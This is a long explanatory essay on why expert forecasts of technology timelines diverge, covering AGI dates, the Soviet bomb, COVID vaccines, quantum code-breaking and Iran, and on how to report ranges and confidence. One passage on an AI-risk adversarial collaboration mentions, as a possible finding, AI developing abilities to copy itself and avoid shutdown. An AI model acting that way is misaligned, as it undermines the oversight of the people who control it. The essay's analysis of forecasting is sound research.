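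Two articles also give different accounts of how Demis Hassabis would test for AGI. In Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), an AI with only the knowledge of 1901 would have to make Einstein's discoveries of 1905.

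Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a poll of 103 AI researchers that used a looser definition. It counted a system as AGI if it could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already existed, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The median answer was three to five years. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that researchers give early dates when the endpoint is modest.

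| Endpoint | Condition | Respondents | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | No major disruption to science | 1,714 AI researchers, October 2023 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | None | 774 AI researchers, October 2023 | 2116 |
| Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work | It happens before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April to May 2026 | 2050 |
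| Same | Same | Its superforecasters, April to May 2026 | 2047 |
| "Weakly general" AI | None | About 1,800 Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| First general AI system | None | About 1,900 Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| A wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person | None stated | 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | 2029 to 2031 |
| Minimal AGI | None stated | Legg, December 2025 | 2028 |
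| Full AGI | None stated | Legg, December 2025 | 2031 to 2034 |
| The full range of human cognitive abilities | None stated | Hassabis, October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 |

### When the definitions match

Some of these gaps disappear when we compare forecasts of the same endpoint made at the same time. Hassabis's definition of AGI is closer to Legg's full AGI than to Legg's minimal AGI. In December 2025, Hassabis's estimate of five to ten years meant roughly 2031 to 2035, and Legg's estimate for full AGI was 2031 to 2034. These estimates nearly agree, although a headline could have contrasted Legg's "2028", which was for minimal AGI, with Hassabis's "up to ten years".

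Company leaders still expect human-level AI much sooner than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel does. Counting from 2026, Hassabis expects to wait two or three years, while the panel's median expert expects to wait about 24, roughly ten times as long. Yet Hassabis is forecasting a harder endpoint, since an AI could outperform most professionals without being able to discover general relativity. If both were forecasting the same event, their estimates would probably be even further apart.

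The panel would also not accept Hassabis's estimate as the early end of its own distribution. A lognormal curve through the experts' 25% and 50% dates gives only about a 1% chance by the end of 2029, after allowing for the 20% who fall outside the condition. The panel's dates are for agreement that AGI exists, which could add a few years but hardly 20.

Different endpoints also don't easily explain why the panel's date is later than the one from the AI Impacts surveys. The panel's AGI doesn't have to do physical work, may cost more than people and can fail at a tenth of the tasks in a job, which should make it arrive earlier than machines that can do everything better and more cheaply. But the panel gave 2050, and the researchers in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 gave 2042. The need for a commercial product, the panel's agreement and the 90th-percentile standard should make the panel's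 date later, but different respondents and different ways of combining their answers may matter more than the endpoints.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much experts differ when they answer identical questions. In the panel's early surveys, about half the total variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even perfectly worded questions would therefore leave much disagreement. The one-half figure covers many subjects, so the share for AGI dates could be higher or lower.

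The remaining disagreement may be about whether AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis said AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning and long-term planning. In the October poll, 52.4% of researchers thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough. People who agree that a breakthrough is needed can still have no common way to estimate how long it will take. Someone who thinks current methods are enough can extrapolate a trend, as the AI Futures Project does in its forecasts for 2027 and 2028.

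Agreement on a date can also hide a disagreement about the endpoint. Ajeya Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that people who expect AGI within a year or two are especially likely to mean a mild version of it. She suspects that many of those who worry least about AI expect AGI soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the physical world. Others think that once AI automates research, it will produce centuries of technical progress within a few years. If both groups answer "2028", a survey about AGI will show a consensus even though they expect very different things to happen afterwards.

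The date of the survey matters too. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds that all five types of expert it reviews have shortened their estimates in recent years, though none seems especially reliable. Hassabis moved his date several years earlier in ten months, so comparing his October statement with a survey from 2024 exaggerates the difference between him and the researchers. Comparing it with the 2026 panel exaggerates the difference much less, because the two are only about five months apart.

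### Todd's comparison of forecasters

Nobody can yet check the dates for AGI, but many of the same groups made short-term forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared those forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders predicted would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

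Todd, a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, also reports forecasts of his own that were too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, which was well above the average forecast, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

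Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Revenue is useful evidence because, unlike a test score, it depends on what customers will pay for.

The largest error concerned mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI seems to have solved one of them. Mathematicians have yet to validate the proof formally, which could take several years. If the proof holds, a result that the median researcher expected to take about 30 years took less than two. Todd's forecast was little better, giving it a 7% chance by December 2027.

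The panel continued to underestimate progress in 2026. Its experts' median forecast was that AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

This is a good reason to give the panel's 2050 less weight, but it is weaker evidence for 2028. The results are not independent, because one period of fast progress raised them all. Anyone who had predicted fast progress would have scored well, including company leaders whose optimism may be the reason they run AI companies. Most of the misses were also on tests that a computer can mark, so Naam's criticism of such tests applies here too. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment and economic growth by now.

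Todd could score only five of his own formal forecasts, and two fell outside his ranges, both because he predicted slower progress than occurred. Company leaders' forecasts are harder to score because they often leave the endpoint vague. If Todd's rule of thumb also held over longer periods, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine years, or 2028 to 2035. But the rule comes from predictions about the next few months, when developers can already see most of what they are about to release, and it may not hold for an AGI that still needs a breakthrough.

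## What the cases share and how much each cause explains

In most of the six cases, forecasters who gave short estimates had picked a different bottleneck from those who gave long ones. They also disagreed about how far quantity could make up for quality, and many did not state a condition their figures depended on.

| Case | Bottleneck in short estimates | Bottleneck in long estimates | Quantity and quality | Condition often left out | Outcome |
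|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | Physics | Factories or uranium ore | Mines and plants; richness of ore and skill of engineers | How much the state would sacrifice | Test in August 1949 |
| COVID-19 vaccine | Trials | The usual stages, plus waits for money | Doses; efficacy | An early candidate works and has ample funding | US authorisation in December 2020, all adults eligible in April 2021 |
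| Breaking RSA-2048 | Size of the machine, which new designs keep reducing | Error rates, links and manufacturing | Qubits; error rate | The preferred hardware design works | Unknown |
| Iranian weapon | Enriching uranium | Weaponization or delivery | Amount of uranium; reliability of the design | Iran decides to build and can reach its uranium | No known weapon |
| Automated AI research | AI's skill at coding and research | Agency, or computing power for experiments | Number of AI researchers; research taste | Nobody deliberately slows development | Unknown |
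| Surveys on human-level AI | Improving current methods | A fundamental breakthrough | Share of tasks; standard of human work to match | No major disruption to science, or AGI arrives before 2100 | Unknown |

Both known outcomes came sooner than most experts had predicted. This is weak evidence for short estimates in general, because we only know how long a process takes if it has finished. Short estimates are most wrong for processes that never finish, and those have no date to enter in the last column.

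### Differences in wording and differences in belief

The 69-year gap in AI Impacts' 2023 survey came almost entirely from wording, because chance decided who answered which question.

The Soviet case is near the other extreme. Groves, Bethe and Seitz all estimated the time to a first bomb, and much of the gap between 20 years and five came from their different beliefs about Soviet factories and ore. Groves's condition of complete secrecy explains some of the gap, though it is unclear how many years it added.

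Most of the gap between the usual ten years to develop a vaccine and the actual 11 months came from conditions such as ample funding, since overlapping the stages and shortening follow-up saved only about three years.

The pre-war estimates for Iran, from 15 days to three years, reflect both kinds of difference. Requiring a deliverable weapon accounts for a factor of six, and the other factor of 12 was probably a real dispute about how much weapons work Iran had left. The difference in endpoint explains 85% of the gap measured in months (30 of about 35), but 42% measured as a ratio (log 6 / log 72). The figure in months would be more useful to a commander planning for a missile, and the ratio to someone comparing how the two agencies think.

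Estimates also differ by forecasting method. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s, compared with 2047 in the AI Impacts survey. But the survey's date had moved by 13 years in a single year, about as much as the gap between methods.

### Swapping one assumption at a time

To measure how much of a gap each assumption explains, an analyst can start with one forecaster's figures, replace them one by one with the other's, and see how much the total changes. Suppose a weapon needs a design and fuel, and work on both starts at the same time. Forecaster A estimates 3 years for the design and 4 for the fuel, so her total is 4 years. Forecaster B estimates 9 years for the design and 10 for the fuel, so his total is 10.

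If the analyst puts B's design time into A's forecast, the total rises from 4 years to 9, and replacing the fuel time as well raises it to 10. The design then seems to explain 5 of the 6 years between the forecasts. But if the analyst replaces the fuel time first, the total rises from 4 years to 10, and replacing the design time adds nothing. How much of the gap the design explains therefore depends on which time the analyst replaces first.

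The usual remedy is to average over both orders. The design gets (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 years and the fuel gets (1 + 6)/2 = 3.5 years, which add up to 6. Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, set out this method for studying inequality. The method uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, explain that this is the only method with all four of the following useful properties. The shares add up to the whole gap. They do not depend on the order in which the assumptions are changed. An assumption that never changes the result gets a share of zero. If the quantity being explained is the sum of two others, each assumption's share is the sum of its shares for those two. The drawback is that the number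 of totals to calculate doubles with each added assumption, from four for two assumptions to 1,024 for ten.

The order matters in the example because the tracks run in parallel. If both forecasters thought the fuel work could start only after the design was finished, their totals would be 7 and 19 years. Each track would then explain 6 of the 12 years in either order.

Two of the real cases have enough published figures for the same exercise. In the quantum example, the estimated wait is 8.9 years assuming an error rate of 0.01% and a doubling of qubits every year, but 29.1 years assuming an error rate of 0.5% and a doubling every two years. For the Automated Coder milestone, the estimates ranged from nine to 44 months, depending on assumptions about how much AI speeds up coding today and how fast that speedup is growing.

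| Gap | Assumption | Effect if swapped first | Effect if swapped second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and fuel, 6 years | Design time | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| | Fuel time | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Breaking RSA-2048, 20.2 years | Error rate | 5.7 | 11.3 | 8.5 |
| | Time for qubits to double | 8.9 | 14.6 | 11.7 |
| Automated Coder, 35 months | Coding uplift today | 22 | 31 | 26.5 |
| | Time for uplift to double | 4 | 13 | 8.5 |

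Disagreement about the quality of the qubits explains about 42% of the gap between the quantum estimates, and disagreement about how fast their number will grow explains the rest. In the AI example, disagreement about how much AI helps engineers now explains three-quarters of the gap, so those two forecasters would gain more from measuring that help than from arguing about how fast it is growing.

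Each duration is the number of doublings multiplied by the time each doubling takes. If the analyst measures the gap as a ratio, the order in which she swaps the inputs no longer affects how much of the gap each one explains. In the AI example, today's uplift contributes a factor of 3.3 and the doubling time a factor of 1.4, which multiply to a nearly fivefold gap.

The AI Futures Project could measure exactly how much each cause explains, because its members use the same model with different settings. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) gave dates for full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model. The post attributes the delay "in significant part" to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before that point. In a comment on the project's blog, one author said that his date had moved by only about two years, from 2027 to 2029, and that he and Lifland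 preferred different settings. Swapping those settings one at a time would replace "significant part" with a number.

### When a gap has no main cause

In the design and fuel example, fuel gets the larger average share, but calling it the main cause would mislead anyone trying to bring the two forecasters together, because the effect of settling either disagreement depends on who changes their mind. If B accepted A's fuel time, his total would fall only from 10 years to 9, and if he accepted her design time instead, it would stay at 10. He would have to accept both to get close to her estimate. A would come within a year of B's estimate if she accepted either of his figures.

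*Prevention of MS Requires Intervention on the Causes of the Disease*, a paper on how genes and environment together cause multiple sclerosis, uses a rectangle to illustrate the difficulty. Nobody can say that its area is due mainly to its length or mainly to its width. But we can explain why two rectangles differ in area, and if they have the same length, the difference is due entirely to their widths.

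An assumption can have a large effect on a forecast date and still explain none of the disagreement between forecasters. The advantage of top researchers' taste matters to both Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts, but it explains hardly any of the gap between the forecasts because the two men nearly agree about it.

The shares also depend on whose forecasts the analyst compares. *Diversity and its causes* recounts a similar objection by the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who argued that the share of variation due to genes depends on which genes and environments are in the population sampled. If everyone on a panel of vaccine experts expects full funding, funding explains none of the spread in their dates. Adding a few members who doubt the funding would raise funding's share, though nothing about vaccines would have changed.

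The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the process. Suppose the fuel track consists of a reactor and a separation plant, which engineers build at the same time. A estimates 4 years for each and B estimates 10, so the totals are still 4 and 10. Averaging over all six orders now attributes only 1.7 years to the design instead of 2.5. If the analyst treats the reactor and the plant as one group, which the method allows, the design's share returns to 2.5 years.

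### Different priors

Forecasters might also disagree because they started from different priors, the beliefs they held before they saw the evidence. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people with identical priors must reach the same estimate if their estimates and their rationality are common knowledge. So when well-informed experts go on disagreeing in public, at least one of those assumptions must be false. According to the paper, the assumption of identical priors is especially doubtful.

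Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Why do forecasters disagree?*, tested whether economists disagreed because of private information or because of different priors and models. They used a survey of an average of 26 private-sector forecasters, who predicted US economic growth and inflation for each year from 1991 to 2008. The forecasters made their first predictions 24 months before the end of each year and updated them monthly until it ended.

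News about the current state of the economy helps most with forecasts a few months ahead and less with longer ones. Patton and Timmermann estimate that less than a third of it still matters after 24 months. Yet forecasters disagreed most about growth two years ahead, which suggests that having different news was not the main reason they disagreed. The standard deviation across their growth forecasts was 0.42 percentage points at 24 months, 0.38 at 12 months and 0.07 at one month.

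The same people also tended to remain optimistic. In growth forecasts made up to 12 months ahead, 63% of the most optimistic third of forecasters were in the top third again the following year, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In forecasts made further ahead, both optimists and pessimists stayed in the same third more than half the time.

Patton and Timmermann then built a statistical model in which forecasters could differ in both their information and their priors. Removing the differences in information barely changed how well the model matched the growth forecasts, but removing the differences in priors made it match them badly at all but the shortest range. The model did worse on inflation, where forecasters disagreed more in the last few months than it could explain.

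This supports part of the account, since it suggests that sharing files will often fail to settle a dispute. But the study does not separate priors from models, and a forecaster's choice of tracks or an exchange rate is part of a model. So we can't tell from it whether economists disagree because they started with different beliefs about growth or because they have different views of how the economy works.

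Disagreement also grows when conditions are unusual. Dovern, Fritsche and Slacalek (2009), in *Disagreement Among Forecasters in G7 Countries*, found that forecasts of growth, unemployment and similar variables were about 40% more spread out in recessions. Patton and Timmermann think forecasters rely more on their prior beliefs at such times. The same may happen when experts estimate how long a crash programme will take, because past experience of ordinary programmes fits several values of λ equally well.

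Experts who estimate how long a one-time process will take, such as a country building its first atomic bomb, get much less correction than economists, who find out every year how accurate their forecasts were. Priors may therefore matter even more to these experts' estimates than to economists'.

### Optimists and interested parties

People who expect a technology to arrive soon may be more likely to work on it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that this makes AI researchers' predicted dates too early, and those of AGI researchers earlier still.

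Selection can produce a large gap even if people in the field know no more than people outside it. Suppose well-informed people's estimates follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 30 years and a log standard deviation of 0.7. If everyone in the more optimistic half joins the field and nobody else does, the median is 19 years inside the field and 48 years outside it. People do not sort themselves into fields this neatly, so the actual effect would be smaller.

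In the predictions AI Impacts collected, AGI researchers gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers. AI Impacts treats this gap as a probable upper limit on the selection effect between the two groups, but acknowledges that greater expertise could explain it instead. The evidence is thin, because the collection has only 41 statements made since 2000, 13 of them by AGI researchers. Selection could still skew the survey results overall, since 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers.

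The theory that optimists are more likely to enter a field does not fit the two cases with known outcomes. Experienced vaccine makers gave longer estimates than virus researchers in general, and people with more access to atomic secrets gave longer estimates than people with less. The recent record on AI also fits the theory poorly. Optimists may well be more likely to enter AI, but Todd found that AI experts' short-term forecasts have so far underestimated progress by less than those of superforecasters or the public.

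Incentives are harder to separate out because they often work through the three causes. An official who wants a short estimate can quote breakout time, leave out the decision to build, or give the early end of the range. Swapping assumptions shows which choice changed the estimate, but not why the official made it.

A better test of an incentive's influence is whether the estimate changes when the incentive does. By that test, the American estimate for Iran holds up, because it stayed at a year or less after Hegseth fired the head of the DIA. An interested party may still be right, as the US Air Force was about the first Soviet bomb. Incentives, priors and optimism also cannot explain the gap between the randomly assigned groups in the AI Impacts survey.

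### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023. It concerned the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100, so its main result is about risk rather than timing.

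Of the 22 participants, 11 were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two AI experts). The other 11, the concerned group, were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and debating, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six members who lowered their estimates cited a change outside the project, saying that politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the gap.

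Each group also looked for cruxes, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change its members' minds. The crux expected to bring the groups closest together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of 5.35%.

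This figure covers only one question, so it does not measure how much of the disagreement all short-term expectations explain together. Adding up the figures for every question would not measure that either, because the answers are probably related and nobody knows how closely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also points out that a single decisive question is unlikely to exist when people disagree this much. If both sides expected the answer to bring them together, they would already be closer.

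*The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* argues that this project showed its reasoning better than similar ones, but reports that the cruxes still did not help improve a personal model of the world. A list of cruxes can identify the evidence that would change someone's mind without explaining how they think AI would cause a catastrophe.

Similarly, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion in an earlier tournament, with incentives to share good arguments, had not materially changed the views of either specialists or superforecasters. Scientists in other adversarial collaborations report more change. In a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. These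 scientists can often run a study to test their disagreement, but no experiment can test a forecast about the year 2100.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed arguments about AI risk and traced each disagreement to the claims behind it. In debates about existential risk, causal claims made up 29% of claims but 40% of the sources of disagreement, while forecasts made up 11% of claims and 26% of the sources. People can thus accept most of the same facts and still disagree about how the process works, as forecasters of durations do when they choose different tracks.

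Rosenberg and colleagues asked one question about dates, which was when AI would replace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Counted from 2023, the waits are 22 and 427 years, a 19-fold difference. Yet both groups put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%, where "powerful" means surpassing human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

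Most of the 405 years between the two medians therefore seem to come after powerful AI arrives. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. If so, the two groups disagreed about what would limit progress to the later endpoint but largely agreed about the earlier one.

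## How to report a range with its conditions and confidence

In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to become at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. A journalist with room for one date could have quoted any of these correctly.

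The philosopher Toby Ord, who uses this forecast to argue against naming single years, thinks almost everyone who hears "four years" will take it to mean between three and five. A reader who knew about long tails would still infer too narrow a range. With the log standard deviation of 0.5 used in earlier examples, a median of four years implies an 80% interval of 2.1 to 7.6 years, whereas Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from about one year to more than 25.

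Single dates also make it hard to see how much a forecaster has changed his mind. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing an old most likely year with a new median. Probabilities for a fixed date avoid this problem. Kokotajlo's early forecast implied a 10–27% chance of reaching a milestone before 2028, and in November his group gave 35–65% for nearly the same milestone.

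### Ord's argument from disagreement

Ord thinks everyone should have a broad probability distribution for when AI will transform the world. He argues that smart, well-informed people disagree so much that a forecaster with a narrow range must think some of them have almost no chance of seeing things more clearly than she does. If they are her equals, they should see things more clearly about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no one person can judge all their evidence. Many of them have broad distributions themselves. Ord's median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years.

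The argument works only if the experts disagree about the same event. The 69-year gap between tasks and occupations came from the wording, so it is no reason to widen a forecast of either. One of Ord's main examples meets this condition, because the widely differing 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil were all about when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs.

The claim about "half the time" is weaker, because forecasters are not all equally good. Suppose one expert has a median of four years and another has a median of 20, each with a log standard deviation of 0.5. A third person who can't tell which of them is right could mix their forecasts, giving each a weight:

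| Weight on the four-year forecast | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.9 years | 2.6 to 30 years |
| 80% | 4.7 years | 2.3 to 20 years |
| 90% | 4.3 years | 2.2 to 12 years |
| 100% | 4.0 years | 2.1 to 7.6 years |

The median depends heavily on the weights, but the late end of the range stays far in the future unless she gives the second expert almost no weight. Ord's conclusion therefore holds even if the experts deserve quite unequal weights.

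Mixing can also count the same opinion twice if the experts have already adjusted their estimates towards one another's. One forecaster who replied to Ord tries to prevent this by stating probabilities close to what he would believe if he deferred to nobody.

A broad distribution made by mixing forecasts protects against the worst error, but it never matches the best forecast. For the Soviet bomb, an equal mixture of the three forecasts compared earlier, with medians of five, eight and 20 years, gives about a 14% chance of a bomb within four years. That is much better than the 20-year forecaster's chance of under 0.1%, but worse than the 33% from the forecaster who was closest.

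### Likelihood and confidence

A range shows how likely the forecaster thinks each date is. It doesn't show how good her evidence is. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, makes analysts treat these as separate judgements in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually called ICD 203. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, does the same, following rules by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. Each has seven standard terms for likelihood:

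| US intelligence term | Probability | IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

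American intelligence analysts call an event with an 85% chance "very likely", while IPCC authors call it "likely". The IPCC's terms also overlap, so anything "virtually certain" is also "likely". Anyone who uses these words should print the numbers next to them. When authors have enough information, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range or a full distribution to the words.

ODNI and the IPCC both express confidence in words rather than percentages. ODNI bases confidence on the analyst's logic, the quantity and quality of her sources, and her understanding of the topic. The IPCC grades the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combines the two grades into one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high".

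The IPCC is stricter about when to give a probability. A report should attach a likelihood to an event only when confidence is high, and where evidence is limited and agreement low, it should state only that. It must not use "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know". On a strict reading of these rules, nobody should publish a probability of human-level AI by 2040. US intelligence agencies do give figures based on weak evidence, as the Defense Intelligence Agency did after the strikes on Iran. The American practice is more useful for durations, provided the forecaster admits how weak the support is, because an official who has to act can do more with a poorly supported 30% than with "limited evidence, low agreement".

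ODNI also forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up. A 2019 critique by the National Intelligence University (2024) argues that the two are "separate but not separable". It calls it nonsensical to judge with low confidence that a country will "almost certainly" invade its neighbour tomorrow, presumably because poor evidence can't usually justify near certainty. It also found that agencies defined confidence differently, that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default, and that the rule about separate sentences had not ended the confusion.

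A clearer way to express confidence is to say how far new evidence would move the estimate. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, argues for giving a precise probability and stating separately how resilient it is. Suppose two analysts both see a 40% chance that a project will finish on time. One expects next month's inspection to move her estimate to 35% or 45%, while the other expects a move to 10% or 70%. The second analyst is much less confident in the 40%, and an official can see that it would be worth waiting for the inspection.

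### Combining conditional estimates

Low resilience often means that a forecast depends on one unsettled condition. Imagine that the fictional island of Corvana is building its first tidal power station and needs imported magnets for the turbines. An engineer gives a 70% chance that the station will be working within five years if the supply of magnets stays open, and 10% if it closes. She sees a 40% chance that it will stay open. Her overall chance is:

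0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34, or 34%

If she left out the 40%, readers would know only that the overall chance was between 10 and 70%. Someone who thought the supply had a 90% chance of staying open would calculate an overall chance of 64%, and someone who gave it 10% would calculate 16%. They would seem to disagree about tidal power when they disagreed only about whether the supply would stay open.

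Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to judge a cause and its effect separately, because the cause may be much less certain. ODNI requires analysts to state any assumption that is the "linchpin" of an argument and to explain what follows if it is wrong. But it doesn't require them to give the assumption a probability, which an official would need to do the engineer's calculation.

If each of the engineer's two conditional forecasts is lognormal with a log standard deviation of 0.5, the full picture looks like this:

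| | Chance within 5 years | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply stays open | 70% | 3.8 years | 2.0 to 7.3 years |
| Supply closes | 10% | 9.5 years | 5.0 to 18 years |
| Overall | 34% | 6.8 years | 2.7 to 15 years |

A newspaper that averaged the two conditional medians would get 6.7 years, which is nearly right by coincidence. A simple average would usually be further off, because it gives each condition the same weight, whatever its probability.

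Even averaging the medians, weighted by probability, can give a badly wrong overall median. Suppose a project has a median of four years if a condition holds and 40 if it fails, and the condition has a 60% chance of holding. The weighted average is 18.4 years, but the project has about an even chance of finishing within 6.5 years, because it nearly always finishes early if the condition holds. If the condition had only a 40% chance of holding and the project would never finish without it, there would be no overall median.

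The safe method is to combine the probabilities for a fixed date before finding the overall median. When the wait would be very different depending on one fact, such as whether Iran has access to its enriched uranium, a report should give a range for each case before the combined range.

Each extra condition doubles the number of cases, so a forecast with three conditions has eight. Few readers will study eight ranges. A forecaster can use the swapping method from the previous section to find the one or two conditions that change the estimated date most, report those, and include the rest in the overall probability.

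### Why experts' ranges are too narrow

A forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the outcome about 80% of the time, but in experiments people's intervals rarely match their stated confidence. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), 43 people gave 95% intervals for 42 facts, such as the height of Mount Everest. Their intervals contained the right answer 43% of the time. The median participant's intervals would have had to be 17 times as wide to reach 95%.

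One group was asked for intervals with 95% certainty, a second gave a best guess with a plus-or-minus error, and a third chose whatever level of precision felt comfortable, as if a friend had asked. The widths of the groups' intervals did not differ significantly, so the first group apparently gave the same sort of answer they would have given in conversation.

Expertise may not help much. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked computing professionals and students at a Californian university about both the computing industry and the university. Experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth than novices' but were also narrower, so they contained the correct answer about as often. This could explain why people who knew most about the Soviet Union or about vaccines could be so sure of dates that were wrong, though nobody recorded their intervals.

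Yaniv and Foster think people give such narrow ranges partly because listeners like them. In an earlier study, they told people that the United Nations had had 159 members in 1987 and asked which estimate was better, "140–150" or "50–300". Ninety per cent preferred the first, although only the second contained the right answer. A forecaster gets credit for a precise answer at once, but any penalty for being wrong comes when the outcome is known, and may never come if that is 20 years away.

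How an interviewer asks for a range affects how often it contains the answer. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman compared asking for a whole 80% range with asking separately for two dates, one that the event has a 10% chance of happening before and one that it has a 90% chance of happening before. An essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern reports that in such a comparison, which used numbers rather than dates, whole ranges contained the answer 39% of the time, and ranges made from separate limits did so 57% of the time.

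These errors would have a large effect on a forecast of duration. Suppose a forecaster gives a median of five years and an 80% interval of 2.6 to 9.5 years. If that interval has only a 57% chance of containing the true duration, a well-calibrated 80% interval would be about 1.8 to 14 years. If the chance is 39%, the well-calibrated interval would be about one to 25 years. General-knowledge quizzes may be a poor guide to professional forecasts, so they don't justify widening a published range by a fixed factor. But they are a good reason to ask forecasters for the two limits separately.

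In another method, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence*, experts give a realistic lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, and then say how confident they are that the range is right. When the intervals were adjusted to a common 80% confidence level, they contained the answer 68% of the time. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups discussing an estimate tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, so they suggest that each member write down a private estimate before the discussion.

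### Precise numbers and public trust

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether the plan would work. They reported that it had "a fair chance of success", which he took as encouragement. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, an early draft of a study, says that the general who wrote the report had meant "not too good".

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, the finished study by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, tested whether numbers do better than words. It rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts of world events to match common verbal categories, including those recommended for intelligence analysts. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so the forecasters' finer distinctions contained real information that was lost in rounding. The forecasts came from a tournament on geopolitical questions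 that organisers could score, and the gain from using numbers may be smaller for a forecast about the 2040s.

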